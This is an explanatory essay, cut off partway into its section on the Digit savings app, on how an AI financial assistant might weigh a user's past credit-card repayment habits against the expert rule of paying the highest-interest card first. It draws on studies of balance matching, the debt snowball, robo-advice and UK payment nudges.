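# Should an AI assistant follow a sound default when its user chooses otherwise?

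## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants now read people's bank accounts, prepare their payments and in some cases spend for them. To do this, an assistant has to infer what its user wants, and the most readily available evidence is the user's past choices. Those choices often break rules that most financial experts endorse. Economists, lawyers and AI developers differ on when an assistant should continue as the user has done, apply the expert rule, or stop and ask.

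Suppose a user owes $3,000 on each of two credit cards, one charging 24% a year and the other 12%. For two years she has split her monthly repayment evenly between them. She has now stopped buying on either card and has $600 a month to pay them off. She asks an assistant to handle the payments but doesn't mention the split.

The expert rule is to pay the minimum on every card, which avoids late fees, and to put everything else on the card with the highest rate. Suppose the minimum is $60 on each card, and each issuer charges a twelfth of the yearly rate every month. Either way, she clears both debts in the eleventh month, but she pays about $556 in interest with the even split and about $469 if she sends $540 a month to the higher-rate card until it is paid off. The $87 difference is 16% of the interest she would pay with the even split. That is worth telling her about, but it doesn't clearly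 justify moving her money in a way she didn't choose.

### Five terms

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. In the textbook version, someone who picks one option when she could have had another for the same money reveals that she prefers the first. The user could have sent most of her money to the more expensive card in any of the past twenty-four months and never did, so by this test she prefers the even split.

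A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, for instance in an instruction to an assistant. Perhaps she wrote, when setting up the assistant, that she wants to get out of debt as cheaply as possible. Her payments conflict with that statement, though both come from her.

A *reflective preference* is what she would want after thinking with good information and without temptation or haste. If she saw the two totals on a quiet evening, she might switch to the cheaper plan at once. Or she might keep the even split, because her sister co-signed the 12% card and she has promised to bring that balance down steadily. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so the assistant has to estimate it, and the estimate can easily become the assistant's designer's opinion of what a sensible person would want.

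A *sound default* is a rule that serves most people's goals well and that an assistant applies unless told otherwise. Paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first, for example, is a sound default. Because such a rule only has to work for most people, it can be sound and still be wrong for the woman with the co-signed card.

An *opt-out default* is an arrangement that takes effect unless the person declines it. The assistant would set one up if it told her that from next month the extra money will go to the 24% card unless she objects. An opt-out default can be unsound, because "opt-out" describes only how an arrangement takes effect, while soundness concerns what a rule does for people. For example, if a card issuer enrolled all its customers in automatic minimum payments unless they declined, many of them would pay a great deal of interest.

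### What past choices can and cannot tell an assistant

Past choices have two advantages as evidence. Anyone with access to the account can observe them, so the assistant needn't rely on the user's memory or her description of herself. They also require the chooser to give something up. A person who keeps paying for an arrangement has at least spent money on it, whereas she could tell a survey that she cares about saving without giving up anything. Following the record of past choices also appeals to developers because it keeps their own views about money out of the matter.

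The argument from cost, though, works only if she knows she is giving up $87. Otherwise, her choice doesn't show that the even split is worth more than $87 to her. Neither card's statement shows that figure, since finding it requires comparing the two. If she has never compared the rates, her payments are evidence about what she knows, and the assistant can learn very little from them about what she values.

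Haste produces a similar record. She may have set up two equal transfers one evening because it took a minute, then left them running, so that all twenty-four payments came from one decision. Limited options can also make the record misleading. If her bank's app had allowed only equal transfers to her cards, the even split would have been the best choice available to her, and an assistant with more options should not copy it.

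Economists often add *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to abandon plans they made earlier. It would explain a user who decides on Sunday to put $600 towards her cards but sends $400 on Friday. It explains the even split less well, since both plans take the same $600 from her this month. An assistant that has spotted a costly pattern still has to work out which mistake, if any, produced it, because the remedies differ. A table of interest rates helps someone who has never compared them but does little for someone who knows the rates and keeps spending the repayment money.

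More months of data won't necessarily show why she splits her payments evenly. She may like to treat the cards alike, or she may never have compared the rates. Both explanations predict an even split every month with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio between them (how much better one explanation predicts the data than the other) is close to 1, and the odds after 24 payments are about the same as after the first. A change in circumstances could separate the two explanations. If the higher-rate card's rate had jumped and she had read the notice and still split evenly, ignorance would look less likely. Asking her could also separate them, and is quicker. AI researchers have raised a general form of this problem as an objection to building systems that aim to satisfy revealed preferences.

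### Five possible responses

With the due date approaching, the assistant has five courses open to it.

| Response | What happens to this month's $600 |
|---|---|
| Follow the past pattern | The assistant sends $300 to each card without comment. |
| Follow it and object | The assistant sends $300 to each card and tells her that the split will cost her about $87 by the end. |
| Ask | The assistant shows her both plans with their totals and waits for her answer. |
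| Apply the default, with notice and an easy way out | The assistant tells her that $540 will go to the 24% card and $60 to the other, and that one tap restores the even split. |
| Override | She has told the assistant to split the money evenly, and it sends $540 and $60 anyway. |

*Override* here means to act against a choice the user has made and not withdrawn. In ordinary talk, people might use the word more broadly, for any departure from what the user usually does.

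Asking the user is often safe, but it has drawbacks that are hard to see in a single example. An assistant that runs a household's finances will meet dozens of habits like this one, and if it asks about each, a user who wanted to be rid of the work will have to answer dozens of questions. She may also fail to answer before the payment is due. The assistant then has to do something with the money, so even a policy of always asking needs a fallback. Sending the $60 minimum to each card would avoid the late fees but leave open what to do with the remaining $480.

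A rough calculation shows when asking her is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that she would keep the even split after seeing both totals. If the assistant silently follows her habit, she loses (1 − *p*) × $87 on average. If it applies the default, she loses *p* × *w* on average, where *w* is the dollar value she puts on not having her money go where she didn't want it. If it asks, she loses *c*, the dollar value of the trouble of reading and replying. With *p* at 0.2 and *c* at $5, following the habit loses about $70, so asking is far better. Asking also beats applying the default whenever *w* is above $25. Notifying her of the change and making it easy to reverse lower *w*, because she can undo it before it bothers her, but only if she reads the notice. The calculation also assumes that her reply matches what she would prefer on reflection, which a hurried reply may not.

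How many questions are worth asking depends on the stakes. With debts and repayments ten times as large, she would lose about $700 on the same assumptions if the assistant said nothing, so a second or third question would be justified. For a gap of $3, no question is worth asking, and the choice is only between following her habit and following the rule.

Two of the five responses fit older concepts. *Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Overriding her instruction in order to save her $87 would be a clear example. *Libertarian paternalism* means steering people towards what is better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Applying the default with notice and an easy way to opt out fits that description, though critics dispute how free the steered person is.

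### Silence, habit and instruction

Whether a response is reasonable depends heavily on what the user has already done or said. People who complain that an assistant "ignored the user's preferences" tend not to distinguish between three situations.

In one case, the user has no record and has said nothing about the split. She got both cards last month, linked them to the assistant and asked it to deal with the bills. The assistant has no choice of hers to override and must make one for her, even if it picks an even split. The argument for the sound default is strongest here, since the assistant knows nothing particular about her to weigh against what is known about people in general.

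In another case, she has a habit, as in this section's opening example. The assistant can only infer that she wants the same payments next month, and her request is ambiguous, since "handle my payments" could mean "keep doing what I do" or "do this better than I have". If the assistant gave her notice and then sent $540 to the more expensive card, it would not be overriding her in the strict sense. Doing so without telling her is harder to defend, because she has good reason to expect the usual payments. If the change upsets an arrangement she never mentioned, such as the promise to her sister, she will find out too late.

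In the last case, she has explicitly told the assistant to split the money evenly. Unlike a habit, an instruction applies to future payments, and departing from it is an override whatever the assistant says afterwards. The assistant can still follow the instruction and object, or ask her to reconsider before the payment goes out. An instruction can also become outdated. If she gave this one when both cards charged 12%, and one issuer has since doubled its rate, she has not withdrawn her choice, but she made it when the facts were different. Asking whether she still wants an even split respects her authority over the money better than following the instruction or changing the payment without telling her.

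The boundary between a habit and an instruction moves easily, because a user can turn one into the other by saying "do it the way I always have," even if she has forgotten what the habit was.

### What assistants may do with money in late 2026

Developers and banks decide which of the five responses an assistant can carry out. In early November, Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) announced a beta feature for paying US subscribers that reads balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions from linked accounts, but cannot move, manage or invest money. ChatGPT's bank connection, launched in May, is also read-only, according to Quartz (2026). Penny, the assistant from the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple, can prepare transfers, invoice payments and trades, but completes them only after the client confirms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple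 launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026). For shopping, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service, open first to US Pro subscribers, that lets agents make purchases, each requiring the user's approval and a security check. Mastercard gives agents more freedom with a virtual card that lets them buy without asking each time, although the cardholder may cap the spending, restrict the retailers or require approval, according to Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Within one week, four large US financial firms, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab, said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, although authorised connections may still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

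For the woman with two cards, a read-only assistant can find the pattern and work out what it costs, but she makes the payments herself. An assistant with powers like Penny's could fill in the amounts and wait for her to confirm them. Requiring her confirmation prevents payments she has not approved, but it does not settle whether the screen should show $300 and $300 or $540 and $60. If she confirms without reading, whoever chose those amounts has decided how much she pays on each card.

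It is unclear how often people do that. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI system's output into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. They warn that human approval can become a quick endorsement of whatever the machine proposes. They also acknowledge that most existing studies measure intentions or self-reported use rather than observing people rely on AI in decisions that matter. The available surveys have the same weakness. Sataua cites one, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. These stated preferences about clothes give little idea of how carefully the same people would read a prepared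 card payment.

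## Paying off several credit cards

A short proof shows why a borrower should pay every minimum and then put the rest of her money towards the card with the highest rate. Say she has a fixed total to repay this month and has sent a pound more than the minimum to a 12% card while she still owes money on a 24% card. If she moves that pound to the 24% card, she owes the same in total, but the pound still outstanding costs her 12% a year instead of 24%. She can repeat this until the 12% card gets only its minimum or the 24% card is cleared. No other split of the same total that covers the minimums then leaves her with less interest next month, and she can improve any later month's plan in the same way. The minimums come first because missing one puts a mark on her credit file and incurs a late fee.

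The proof doesn't depend on how patient she is or how she feels about risk, which is rare in household finance. Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2018) write in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?* that "it is hard to think of a (reasonable) scenario" in which paying the least interest would be the wrong aim. But the proof assumes that the total repayment is fixed, and the most serious objection to the rule is that the order of repayment can change that total.

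### One month's repayment, five ways

*Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022) describes a UK trial of automated advice that gave participants a set of repayment problems. In one, a borrower has £1,000 to divide among three debts: £1,040.55 at 22.5%, £466.74 at 45.9% and £879.04 at 49.5%. This version has no minimum payments.

UK lenders quote an annual percentage rate (APR) that includes compounding, so the monthly rate is (1 + APR)^(1/12) − 1, not a twelfth of the APR. The monthly rates on these debts are 1.706%, 3.198% and 3.408%. If the borrower repaid nothing, she would owe £62.63 in interest next month.

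If she pays the highest rate first, she clears the £879.04 debt and puts the remaining £120.96 towards the one at 45.9%. That leaves £345.78 at 3.198% a month, which costs £11.06, and the full £1,040.55 of the 22.5% debt at 1.706% a month, which costs £17.75, for a total of £28.81 in interest. Her worst option is to put all £1,000 towards the 22.5% debt, which leaves £45.57 of interest.

*Balance matching* means splitting repayments across debts in proportion to their balances, whatever the interest rates. She owes a total of £2,386.33, and the three debts make up 43.6%, 19.6% and 36.8% of it, so she splits her £1,000 into payments of £436.05, £195.59 and £368.36. The £1,000 is 41.9% of the total, so each debt falls by 41.9%, and so does next month's interest, from £62.63 to £36.38.

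If she pays the smallest balance first, she clears the £466.74 debt and puts the remaining £533.26 towards the next smallest, the one at 49.5%. That leaves £345.78 on that card, which accrues £11.78 in interest at 3.408% a month. The largest debt again accrues £17.75, for a total of £29.53.

| Plan | To the 22.5% debt | To the 45.9% debt | To the 49.5% debt | Interest next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
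| Highest rate first | £0 | £120.96 | £879.04 | £28.81 |
| Smallest balance first | £0 | £466.74 | £533.26 | £29.53 |
| Even split | £333.33 | £333.33 | £333.33 | £34.93 |
| Balance matching | £436.05 | £195.59 | £368.36 | £36.38 |
| Everything to the lowest rate | £1,000 | £0 | £0 | £45.57 |

Paying the smallest debt first costs only 72p more than the best plan, while balance matching costs £7.57 more. The expensive mistake here is sending any money to the 22.5% debt, and paying the smallest first avoids it partly by luck. If the smallest and largest debts swapped interest rates, paying the smallest first would cost £7.69 more next month than paying the highest rate first.

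### How people divide their repayments

Gathergood and colleagues obtained monthly records for 2013 and 2014 on a representative 10% sample of customers from five UK card issuers, which together had over 40% of the market. An anonymous identifier linked each person's cards across issuers, which most card datasets don't allow. The main sample has 394,111 monthly observations of people with exactly two cards in the data and debt on both. The researchers left out people who paid exactly the minimum on each card, so the results describe only borrowers who could have divided their payments differently.

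The two cards' rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. To minimise interest, the borrowers should have sent 70.7% of their payments to the higher-rate card in an average month, but they sent 51.2%. Of the money they paid above the minimums, they should have sent 97.1% to that card but sent 51.5%, which is about what people would send if they ignored the rates. Gathergood and colleagues note that Ponce, Seira and Zamarripa had found nearly the same thing in Mexico, where credit cards are much less common, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

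Most people would save only a modest amount. If borrowers could immediately move their balances to their cheaper cards, up to the credit limits, those with two cards would save an average of £65 a year and those with five would save £248. A tenth of the five-card group would save £927 or more.

The misallocated share stayed flat even where the two rates were more than 15 points apart, and people repaying £800 a month did no better than people repaying much less. This counts against the theory that people ignore the rates because working out the best split takes a fixed effort that the saving doesn't justify. If that were the reason, the share should fall as the stakes rise. The share also didn't fall in the months after someone opened the higher-rate card, as it should have if people were learning.

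This flat line is the study's most useful result for an assistant trying to infer a preference from past payments. Borrowers who know what their habit costs, and keep it to save effort or because they like to treat their cards alike, should become readier to drop it as the cost rises, while borrowers who have never noticed the cost won't react to it. On average, the UK borrowers didn't react. This doesn't prove they hadn't noticed, because the stakes weren't randomly assigned and people with large balances may differ from others in ways that hide a response. Gathergood and colleagues also concede that even modest effort, if required every month, could outweigh the savings. Still, if borrowers were knowingly choosing the habit, it would be odd for those with a lot to gain to do no better than those with little.

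Instead, borrowers' payments look a good deal like balance matching. The researchers compared the rule's predictions with a random guess and with machine-learning models trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Balance matching closed slightly more than half of the gap in accuracy between the random guess and the best model. Paying the smallest balance first, and several other rules of thumb based on balances and credit limits, mostly closed less than a quarter of it. Balance matching also came closer than the interest-minimising rule to what people actually paid in about two-thirds of monthly observations. When it was the best fit for someone in one month, it was the best fit again the next month 83% of the time. In the machine-learning models, balances were the most useful predictor of payments and interest rates the least useful.

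The reason people do this is less clear. One possible reason is that card statements print the balance prominently and in pounds, like the payment, while the interest rate is a percentage printed less conspicuously. People might also repay a constant percentage of each balance, which produces the same pattern. *How to Help Consumers Reduce Interest Payments Across Multiple Credit Card Accounts* (Hirshman and Sussman, 2021) reports that minimum payments alter how people divide money among cards, which suggests that many borrowers have no settled view of the right split. But payment records alone can't rule out a possibility raised in the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the UK study, that balance matching partly reflects a moral preference for repaying more to the creditor to whom one owes more.

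A US follow-up supports the description of the habit but can't show that it is a mistake. *How Do Americans Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) analysed 713,157 monthly observations from the credit bureau TransUnion. Balance matching predicted payments better than a random guess in 67.4% of them, close to the UK figure of 67.2%. An even split did about as well, and came closer to the actual payments than balance matching in 51% of direct comparisons. The bureau's data contain no interest rates, so they can't show how much money Americans lose by repaying this way. The woman with $3,000 on each of two cards could be following either habit, since both produce the same payments when balances are equal.

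### Whether small wins change the total

Advocates of the "debt snowball" tell people to clear the smallest balance first, whatever its interest rate. The US radio host Dave Ramsey, who popularised the method, argues that clearing a debt early motivates people to keep going until they have paid off the rest. If he is right, the order of repayment affects how much people repay, and a plan that incurs some avoidable interest could still get them out of debt sooner.

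People seem to like closing accounts. In a 2011 paper, *Winning the Battle but Losing the War*, Amar, Ariely and colleagues asked 171 viewers of the financial news channel CNBC to imagine owing $100 at 10% and $1,000 at 15%, with a government rebate to spend on the debts. Viewers with a $1,000 rebate put an average of $12.62 on the 10% debt. Those with a $100 rebate, which could clear only the small debt, put $32.41 there. The researchers also surveyed 43 people with real debts on several cards. On average, the smallest debt made up 16% of what they owed but 27% of what they planned to repay, more than balance matching would give it.

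The researchers then built a game with cash prizes. Players had six debts, ranging from $3,000 at 2.5% to $60,000 at 4%, and received $5,000 in each of 25 rounds plus three bonuses. A player who always paid the debt with the highest rate first would end with $29,428 of debt, while one who always paid the smallest debt first would end with $47,861. None of the 162 students followed the highest-rate rule throughout, and the average player ended $12,051 worse off than necessary. By the end, 70% had cleared the smallest debt and 40% had cleared the one with the highest rate.

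In a later version with 75 students, players who saw how much interest each debt had cost them so far finished owing $36,089, compared with $38,848 for players who didn't. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, players preferred to pay off small debts partly because they couldn't see how much interest each debt had cost them.

*Small Victories* (Brown and Lahey, 2015) objects that the game could not have detected a motivational benefit. Players got the same $5,000 a round however encouraged they felt, so early wins could not raise their income for repayments. The objection is fair, but one group of players could choose how much of the money to hold back. In that group, 64% of those who held some back in every round cleared the four smallest debts, compared with 37% of the others, which is not what Ramsey would predict.

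Evidence from real debtors is more favourable to him. Gal and McShane (2012), in *Can Fighting Small Battles Help Win the War?*, examined nearly 6,000 people in a debt-settlement programme, according to Business Standard's *To get out of debt, it may help to think small*. They found that closing accounts predicted clearing the whole debt, regardless of how much money the closed accounts had held. Among people with identical debts and similar payments, those who closed more accounts were more likely to clear the rest, according to an article from Northwestern University (2015). But the researchers only observed who closed accounts, and those people may have been more determined from the start. Debt-settlement clients also face a different problem from a cardholder who pays on time and wants to save interest, because a company bargains with their creditors to accept less than the full amount.

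*Repayment Concentration and Consumer Motivation to Get Out of Debt* (Kettle, Trudel and colleagues, 2016) combined three experiments with a field study of people who had several debts. People who concentrated their repayments on one account tended to be more motivated and to repay more aggressively than people who spread them across accounts. The effect was strongest when the money went to the smallest account, because people judged their overall progress by whichever account had shrunk by the largest proportion.

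This finding counts more against balance matching than against the expert rule. Balance matching shrinks every debt by the same proportion, 41.9% in the worked example, so no account gives the borrower a sense of progress. Paying the highest rate first concentrates the money, and in the example it clears a whole debt in the first month.

To measure the motivational gain, Brown and Lahey gave 91 people at Texas A&M University up to 30 minutes to type 150 random ten-character strings, with extra pay for finishing early. The strings were arranged in five columns, which grew from 10 strings to 50 for some participants, shrank from 50 to 10 for others, and had 30 each for the rest. People with growing columns took 11.08 seconds per string, compared with 12.13 for those with equal columns and 12.50 for those with shrinking ones. Of the people with growing columns, 71% finished in time, compared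 with 48% of those with shrinking columns.

The fastest group worked about 13% faster than the slowest, and Brown and Lahey asked how much extra interest a gain of that size could offset. Suppose a borrower has two $10,000 loans, one of them at 10%, and puts $300 a month towards one loan at a time. If starting with the 10% loan encouraged her to pay $339 a month instead, she would be out of debt sooner than under the highest-rate rule as long as the other loan charged no more than 16%. She would pay less in total only if it charged no more than 12%.

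The 13% is an illustration, because typing random characters is very different from repaying a loan. Any other figure would also give a limit, though, and the average gap in the UK data is 6.3 points, well above the two points at which small wins stop saving this borrower money. Brown and Lahey also let 70 new participants choose their own order, and only 16 chose growing columns. People had worked fastest in that order, but it was the least popular, so an assistant can't count on users to pick the plan that would motivate them most.

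A user can get small wins while paying the highest-rate card first. In *"Repayment-by-Purchase" Increases Consumer Debt Repayment*, Donnelly, Lamberton and colleagues (2024) tested a format in which customers direct payments at particular items or categories on the bill, such as a restaurant meal or a hotel stay. Across a field experiment with Commonwealth Bank of Australia and five laboratory studies, the format increased the percentage of debt repaid by an average of 17.32%. An assistant could in principle offer it on the highest-rate card, which would spare the user the extra interest of paying another card first.

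J-PAL's *Can reframing large debt burdens into smaller goals help individuals reduce debt?* describes a randomised trial that could help settle how much small goals matter to real debtors. It involves 4,200 clients of a non-profit debt-management provider, where only about a third of clients complete their repayment plans. J-PAL lists the results as forthcoming. The trial varies the messages that clients receive and not the order in which they repay, so even a clear result would not show how much the order matters.

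### Savings beside card debt

The argument from interest rates also applies to savings. Someone with $1,000 in an account that pays 4% and at least as much debt on a card that charges 24% loses about $200 a year by not using the savings to pay down the card. Economists call holding savings and card debt at the same time *co-holding*.

In one version of Amar and colleagues' debt game, players could keep cash in an account that paid 2%, while every debt charged at least that much interest, and 44% of them kept some cash back in every round. Players in this version finished with an average debt of $44,513, compared with $38,371 for players who had to spend all their cash on repayments. A later report on the same research project, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, lists "irrational savings of cash" among the biases the game revealed.

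The label fits the game, where no car could break down and players had no use for cash except repaying debt, but a household has other uses for cash. A borrower who repays her card can still charge a new fridge to it if the old one fails, but only if the issuer hasn't cut her credit limit, and Amar and colleagues mention that cautious lenders had been cutting limits. She also can't pay every bill by card, and for many tenants the exceptions include the rent. Cash that covers a month's rent therefore protects her in a way that unused credit doesn't, and that may be worth about $17 a month. This doesn't justify the same choice for someone with $10,000 in savings and $3,000 on a card, who could clear the card today and still have $7,000.

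Self-control is another possible reason. She may expect that if she paid $1,000 off the card, she would soon charge that much again, whereas she never touches the savings account. Keeping the debt would then be a costly way to restrain her spending. An assistant can check the account history to see what she did after earlier large repayments. If the balance climbed back each time, her caution has some basis.

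### Errors and possible reasons

Balance matching is the easiest of these departures from the rule to call an error. People do it as much when it costs them a lot as when it costs them little, and the evidence on motivation favours concentrating payments over spreading them. Splitting payments evenly has the same weaknesses, and some people who do it may not be deciding how to treat the two cards. In the UK data, even splits were heavily concentrated among people who paid in multiples of £50, so many of them may have rounded both payments to the same figure.

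Paying the smallest balance first costs little when the rates are close. In the worked example it costs 72p, which is good value for a borrower who finds it encouraging. For the method to be worth its cost when the rates are 10 or 15 points apart, the encouragement would have to be much larger than any of these studies has shown.

Some borrowers have reasons other than motivation for departing from the default. Paying down a card that is close to its limit can prevent a fee, and clearing space on one card can make room for a large purchase. Gathergood and colleagues tested rules of both kinds and found that they predicted payments poorly, so an assistant shouldn't assume such a reason without some sign of it in the account. Other reasons, such as a promise to a relative who co-signed a card, wouldn't show up in the account.

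Paying the highest rate first is therefore a sound default. If a user has been splitting her payments in proportion to her balances, an assistant has little reason to abandon that default, though it should show her what each plan would cost in total in case she has a reason for her choice. It should be more hesitant to change the plan of a user whose cards charge similar rates and who has been paying off her smallest balances one after another. Switching would save her very little, and if she got discouraged and began paying only the minimums, the extra interest would soon exceed the saving.

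## Three attempts to steer or automate household money

An assistant that has found a cheaper plan can offer it to the user, hide the more expensive option, or move the user's money itself. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has run large randomised trials of offering advice and of hiding an option. Digit, a US savings app, used an algorithm to move its customers' money, and a US regulator fined it in 2022 for deceiving customers about the risks.

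### Offering the cheapest plan

The trial by Chak and colleagues, the source of the earlier three-debt example, ran online in summer 2020. Its 3,423 subjects, a sample meant to represent UK adults, each worked through nine repayment problems. Some problems listed only balances and interest rates. Others added minimum payments and late fees, and the hardest also included irrelevant details.

Everyone solved the first three problems alone. For the next three, the researchers randomly divided the subjects into five groups. One group continued alone, and the other four could use an automated adviser. Two of those four could get the advice free, and two had to bid for it. In each pair, one group also got a short explanation of the reasoning. When a subject obtained the advice, the cheapest split appeared on her screen already filled in. The researchers told her that it was optimal and that she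 could change it. Everyone then solved the last three problems alone, so the researchers could check whether the advice had taught people anything.

Chak and colleagues scored each answer by the share of the possible saving that it gave up:

share given up = (interest and fees paid − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

A plan's score is the share of the possible saving it gives up, from 0% for the cheapest plan to 100% for the most expensive. In the example with three debts, balance matching gives up 45% and paying the smallest debt first gives up 4%. On the first three problems, subjects gave up 21.9% on average. The researchers estimated that such mistakes would cost a US family with $6,270 of card debt, the average at the time, about $222 a year.

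People who took the free advice gave up 19.6 percentage points less than people without it, so their losses nearly disappeared. Among everyone offered free advice, including those who declined it, the improvement was 14.6 points. Refusals account for almost all of the difference, because subjects accepted the free adviser on 75.3% of the problems, and 75.3% of 19.6 is 14.8. Only 5.7% of those who took the advice then changed the split.

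Most of the resistance therefore came before people had seen the advice. A developer who counted only users' edits to the figures would conclude that about one in eighteen disagreed, and would miss the quarter of offers that people turned down.

Subjects accepted the free adviser on 80.5% of problems when it came without an explanation and on 69.9% when it came with one, although the recommended split was the same. The trial doesn't establish why, but the explanation appeared before the answer, so it may have annoyed people who only wanted the answer. An assistant could avoid this by showing the totals first and the reasoning only when the user taps for it.

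Subjects who said they trusted algorithms were more likely to take the free advice and less likely to change it. But the researchers asked about trust only at the end, so using or refusing the adviser may have influenced the answers. Financial literacy didn't predict who took the free advice, but people with the lowest literacy scores gained the most because they had been losing the most.

To measure how much people valued the advice, the researchers asked subjects in the bidding groups for the most they would pay for it on each problem. A computer then drew a random price, and subjects who had bid more bought the advice at that price. A subject's bid determined only whether she bought the advice, not what she paid, so she had no reason to misstate its value to her.

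Bids averaged 34.7% of the gap between the most expensive and the cheapest plan, well above the 21.9% that people had been losing when they chose on their own. Chak and colleagues suggest that subjects underestimated their skill, or would pay to avoid the effort and worry. In the closing survey, 71% liked the adviser because it was quick and easy, and 30% because they didn't have to think about the problem.

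Another explanation is that the screen misled them. It showed the most that anyone could save compared with the worst possible plan. In the example with three debts, that was £16.76, but someone who made mistakes of average size would gain only about £3.67 from advice. A subject who took £16.76 as her own likely gain would have bid too much. An assistant that advertises its savings against the worst plan would mislead its users too. For the woman with two cards, it should compare its plan with the even split she already uses.

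The advice didn't teach people the rule. Subjects who worked alone throughout went from giving up 21.3% on the first three problems to 18.7% on the last three. Those given an adviser but no explanation went from 21.9% to 20.8%, and those given both went from 22.2% to 20.2%. The differences are small, and three assisted problems gave people little chance to learn. Still, Boston College (2025), where one of the researchers teaches, reports that people who had used the advice made the usual mistakes, such as sending the same amount to every card, when they had to work alone again.

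This makes past payments harder to use as evidence. If a user accepted pre-filled amounts for two years, her record would show her always paying down the highest-rate debt first, even if she had never understood that rule or decided that she agreed with it. An assistant that treated the record as her revealed preference would be learning from its own suggestions.

The trial also can't show that people want to minimise interest, because the researchers told subjects to do so, told them that a best answer existed, and paid them 10p for every hypothetical £8 they saved, up to £2. The debts were imaginary, and no subject had promised a sister to pay down a particular balance. Most people evidently accept a computer's arithmetic once someone else has set the goal, but the trial gives little indication of how many would leave a pre-filled split of $540 and $60 unchanged if the cards were their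 own and they had other reasons to care how the money was divided.

### Hiding the minimum payment

UK cardholders who set up automatic payments usually choose between paying the minimum, a fixed sum, or the full balance each month. If the fixed sum is below the minimum in any month, it rises to the minimum.

Paying only the minimum clears a credit card debt very slowly, because the minimum shrinks along with the debt. Someone who owes £1,000 at 18.9% and buys nothing more on the card starts by paying about £25 a month and takes eighteen and a half years to finish. Fixing the payment at £25 would clear the debt in just over five years and save more than £750 in interest. In an earlier survey of UK cardholders who automatically paid the minimum, 96% underestimated how long repayment would take.

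Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, tested whether hiding the option to pay only the minimum automatically would reduce debt. The experiment covered 40,708 cards that a large UK lender issued between February and May 2017. When customers asked to set up automatic payments online, the lender's website randomly showed some of them three options (the minimum, a fixed sum or the full balance) and the rest only the fixed sum and the full balance.

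Customers could still choose to pay the minimum by phoning to ask for it or by entering a fixed sum of £5 or less, which has the same effect. After thirty days, the website showed the option to everyone. The design fits the definition of libertarian paternalism, although the researchers didn't expect many people to notice the £5 route.

| Outcome | With the minimum option shown | Change when the lender hid it |
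|---|---|---|
| Automatic minimum payment, second statement | 36.9% | down 27.3 points |
| Automatic fixed payment, second statement | about 29% | up 20.9 points |
| Any automatic payment, second statement | 80.2% | down 5.1 points |
| Paid exactly the minimum, seventh statement | 30.1% | down 7.1 points |
| Missed the payment, seventh statement | 3.7% | up 0.4 points |
| Average debt left after payment, seventh statement | £1,963 | up £4, not statistically significant |

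The researchers calculate that debt would have fallen by about 4.5%, or roughly £88 on the average balance, if the only effect had been to move people between payment options. Their 95% confidence interval for the actual change runs from a fall of £30 to a rise of £38, so the experiment was large enough to detect the expected fall, and it didn't happen. Customers also didn't spend more on the card, which would have been the obvious way to cancel the benefit.

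This is partly because many people chose low fixed sums. At the seventh statement, hiding the option had raised the share of customers with a fixed payment by 16.7 percentage points, but it had raised the share with a fixed payment above that month's minimum by only 8.6 points. These were new cards, and as balances grew, the minimum caught up with many of the sums people had chosen at the start.

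Other customers gave up on automatic payments when they didn't see the option they wanted. They then had to remember to pay each month, and Guttman-Kenney and colleagues attribute the small rise in missed payments to this. The rise was in single missed payments, which bring a late fee, and not in serious arrears.

Among people who set up automatic payments, those who hadn't seen the minimum option paid £62 more automatically over the seven statements than those who had, but £57 less manually, which nearly cancelled out the increase. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because hiding the option also changed who enrolled.

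Among customers who had seen all three options and used automatic payments, only 8.5% also paid by hand in the seventh month, yet manual payments made up 45% of all the money the group had repaid since opening their cards. Many of these customers seem to have set up the automatic payment in case they forgot to pay, and paid more when they could. An assistant would misunderstand them if it took the automatic amount as their considered view of how much to repay.

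The most likely reason for all this is a shortage of cash. The researchers could see daily bank balances for 3,753 customers who also banked with the lender. The median customer had £370 available shortly before opening the card, but the median lowest balance over the previous ninety days was £5, and 84% of customers had dropped to £500 or less at some point. Someone whose account is nearly empty before each payday can't repay more just because a website has stopped offering the minimum.

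Guttman-Kenney and colleagues warn that people may run short of cash for many reasons, including overspending driven by present bias, so the low balances don't prove that customers were making the best of a tight budget. The balances do show that the payment menu wasn't what kept most of them from paying more. The few with plenty of cash may have responded better, but the evidence for this depends on how the researchers measure debt.

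A second lender ran the same experiment but withdrew after a week, before anyone could find out whether debt would fall. Hiding the option had raised fixed-payment enrolment there by 40 percentage points, and the size of the change worried the lender. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues point out that lenders earn interest on card debt, so they have little reason to test ways of reducing it or to publicise the results.

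A default about how much to repay therefore needs more caution than one about which debt to repay first. Moving $240 of the woman's monthly $600 from the card with the lower interest rate to the one with the higher rate takes no extra cash from her bank account. Raising the $600 to $700 takes another $100, and the assistant can't tell from her card statements whether she has it. Even her bank balance on the day of the payment may not show whether she can afford it, since most of these customers had a comfortable balance on an ordinary day but ran close to zero within three months.

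### Moving the money automatically

Digit, an app that charged $5 a month, promised to solve this problem. Customers gave it access to their current accounts, and its algorithm used their transactions to calculate when they could spare money and how much. It then transferred that amount to an account that the company held for their benefit.

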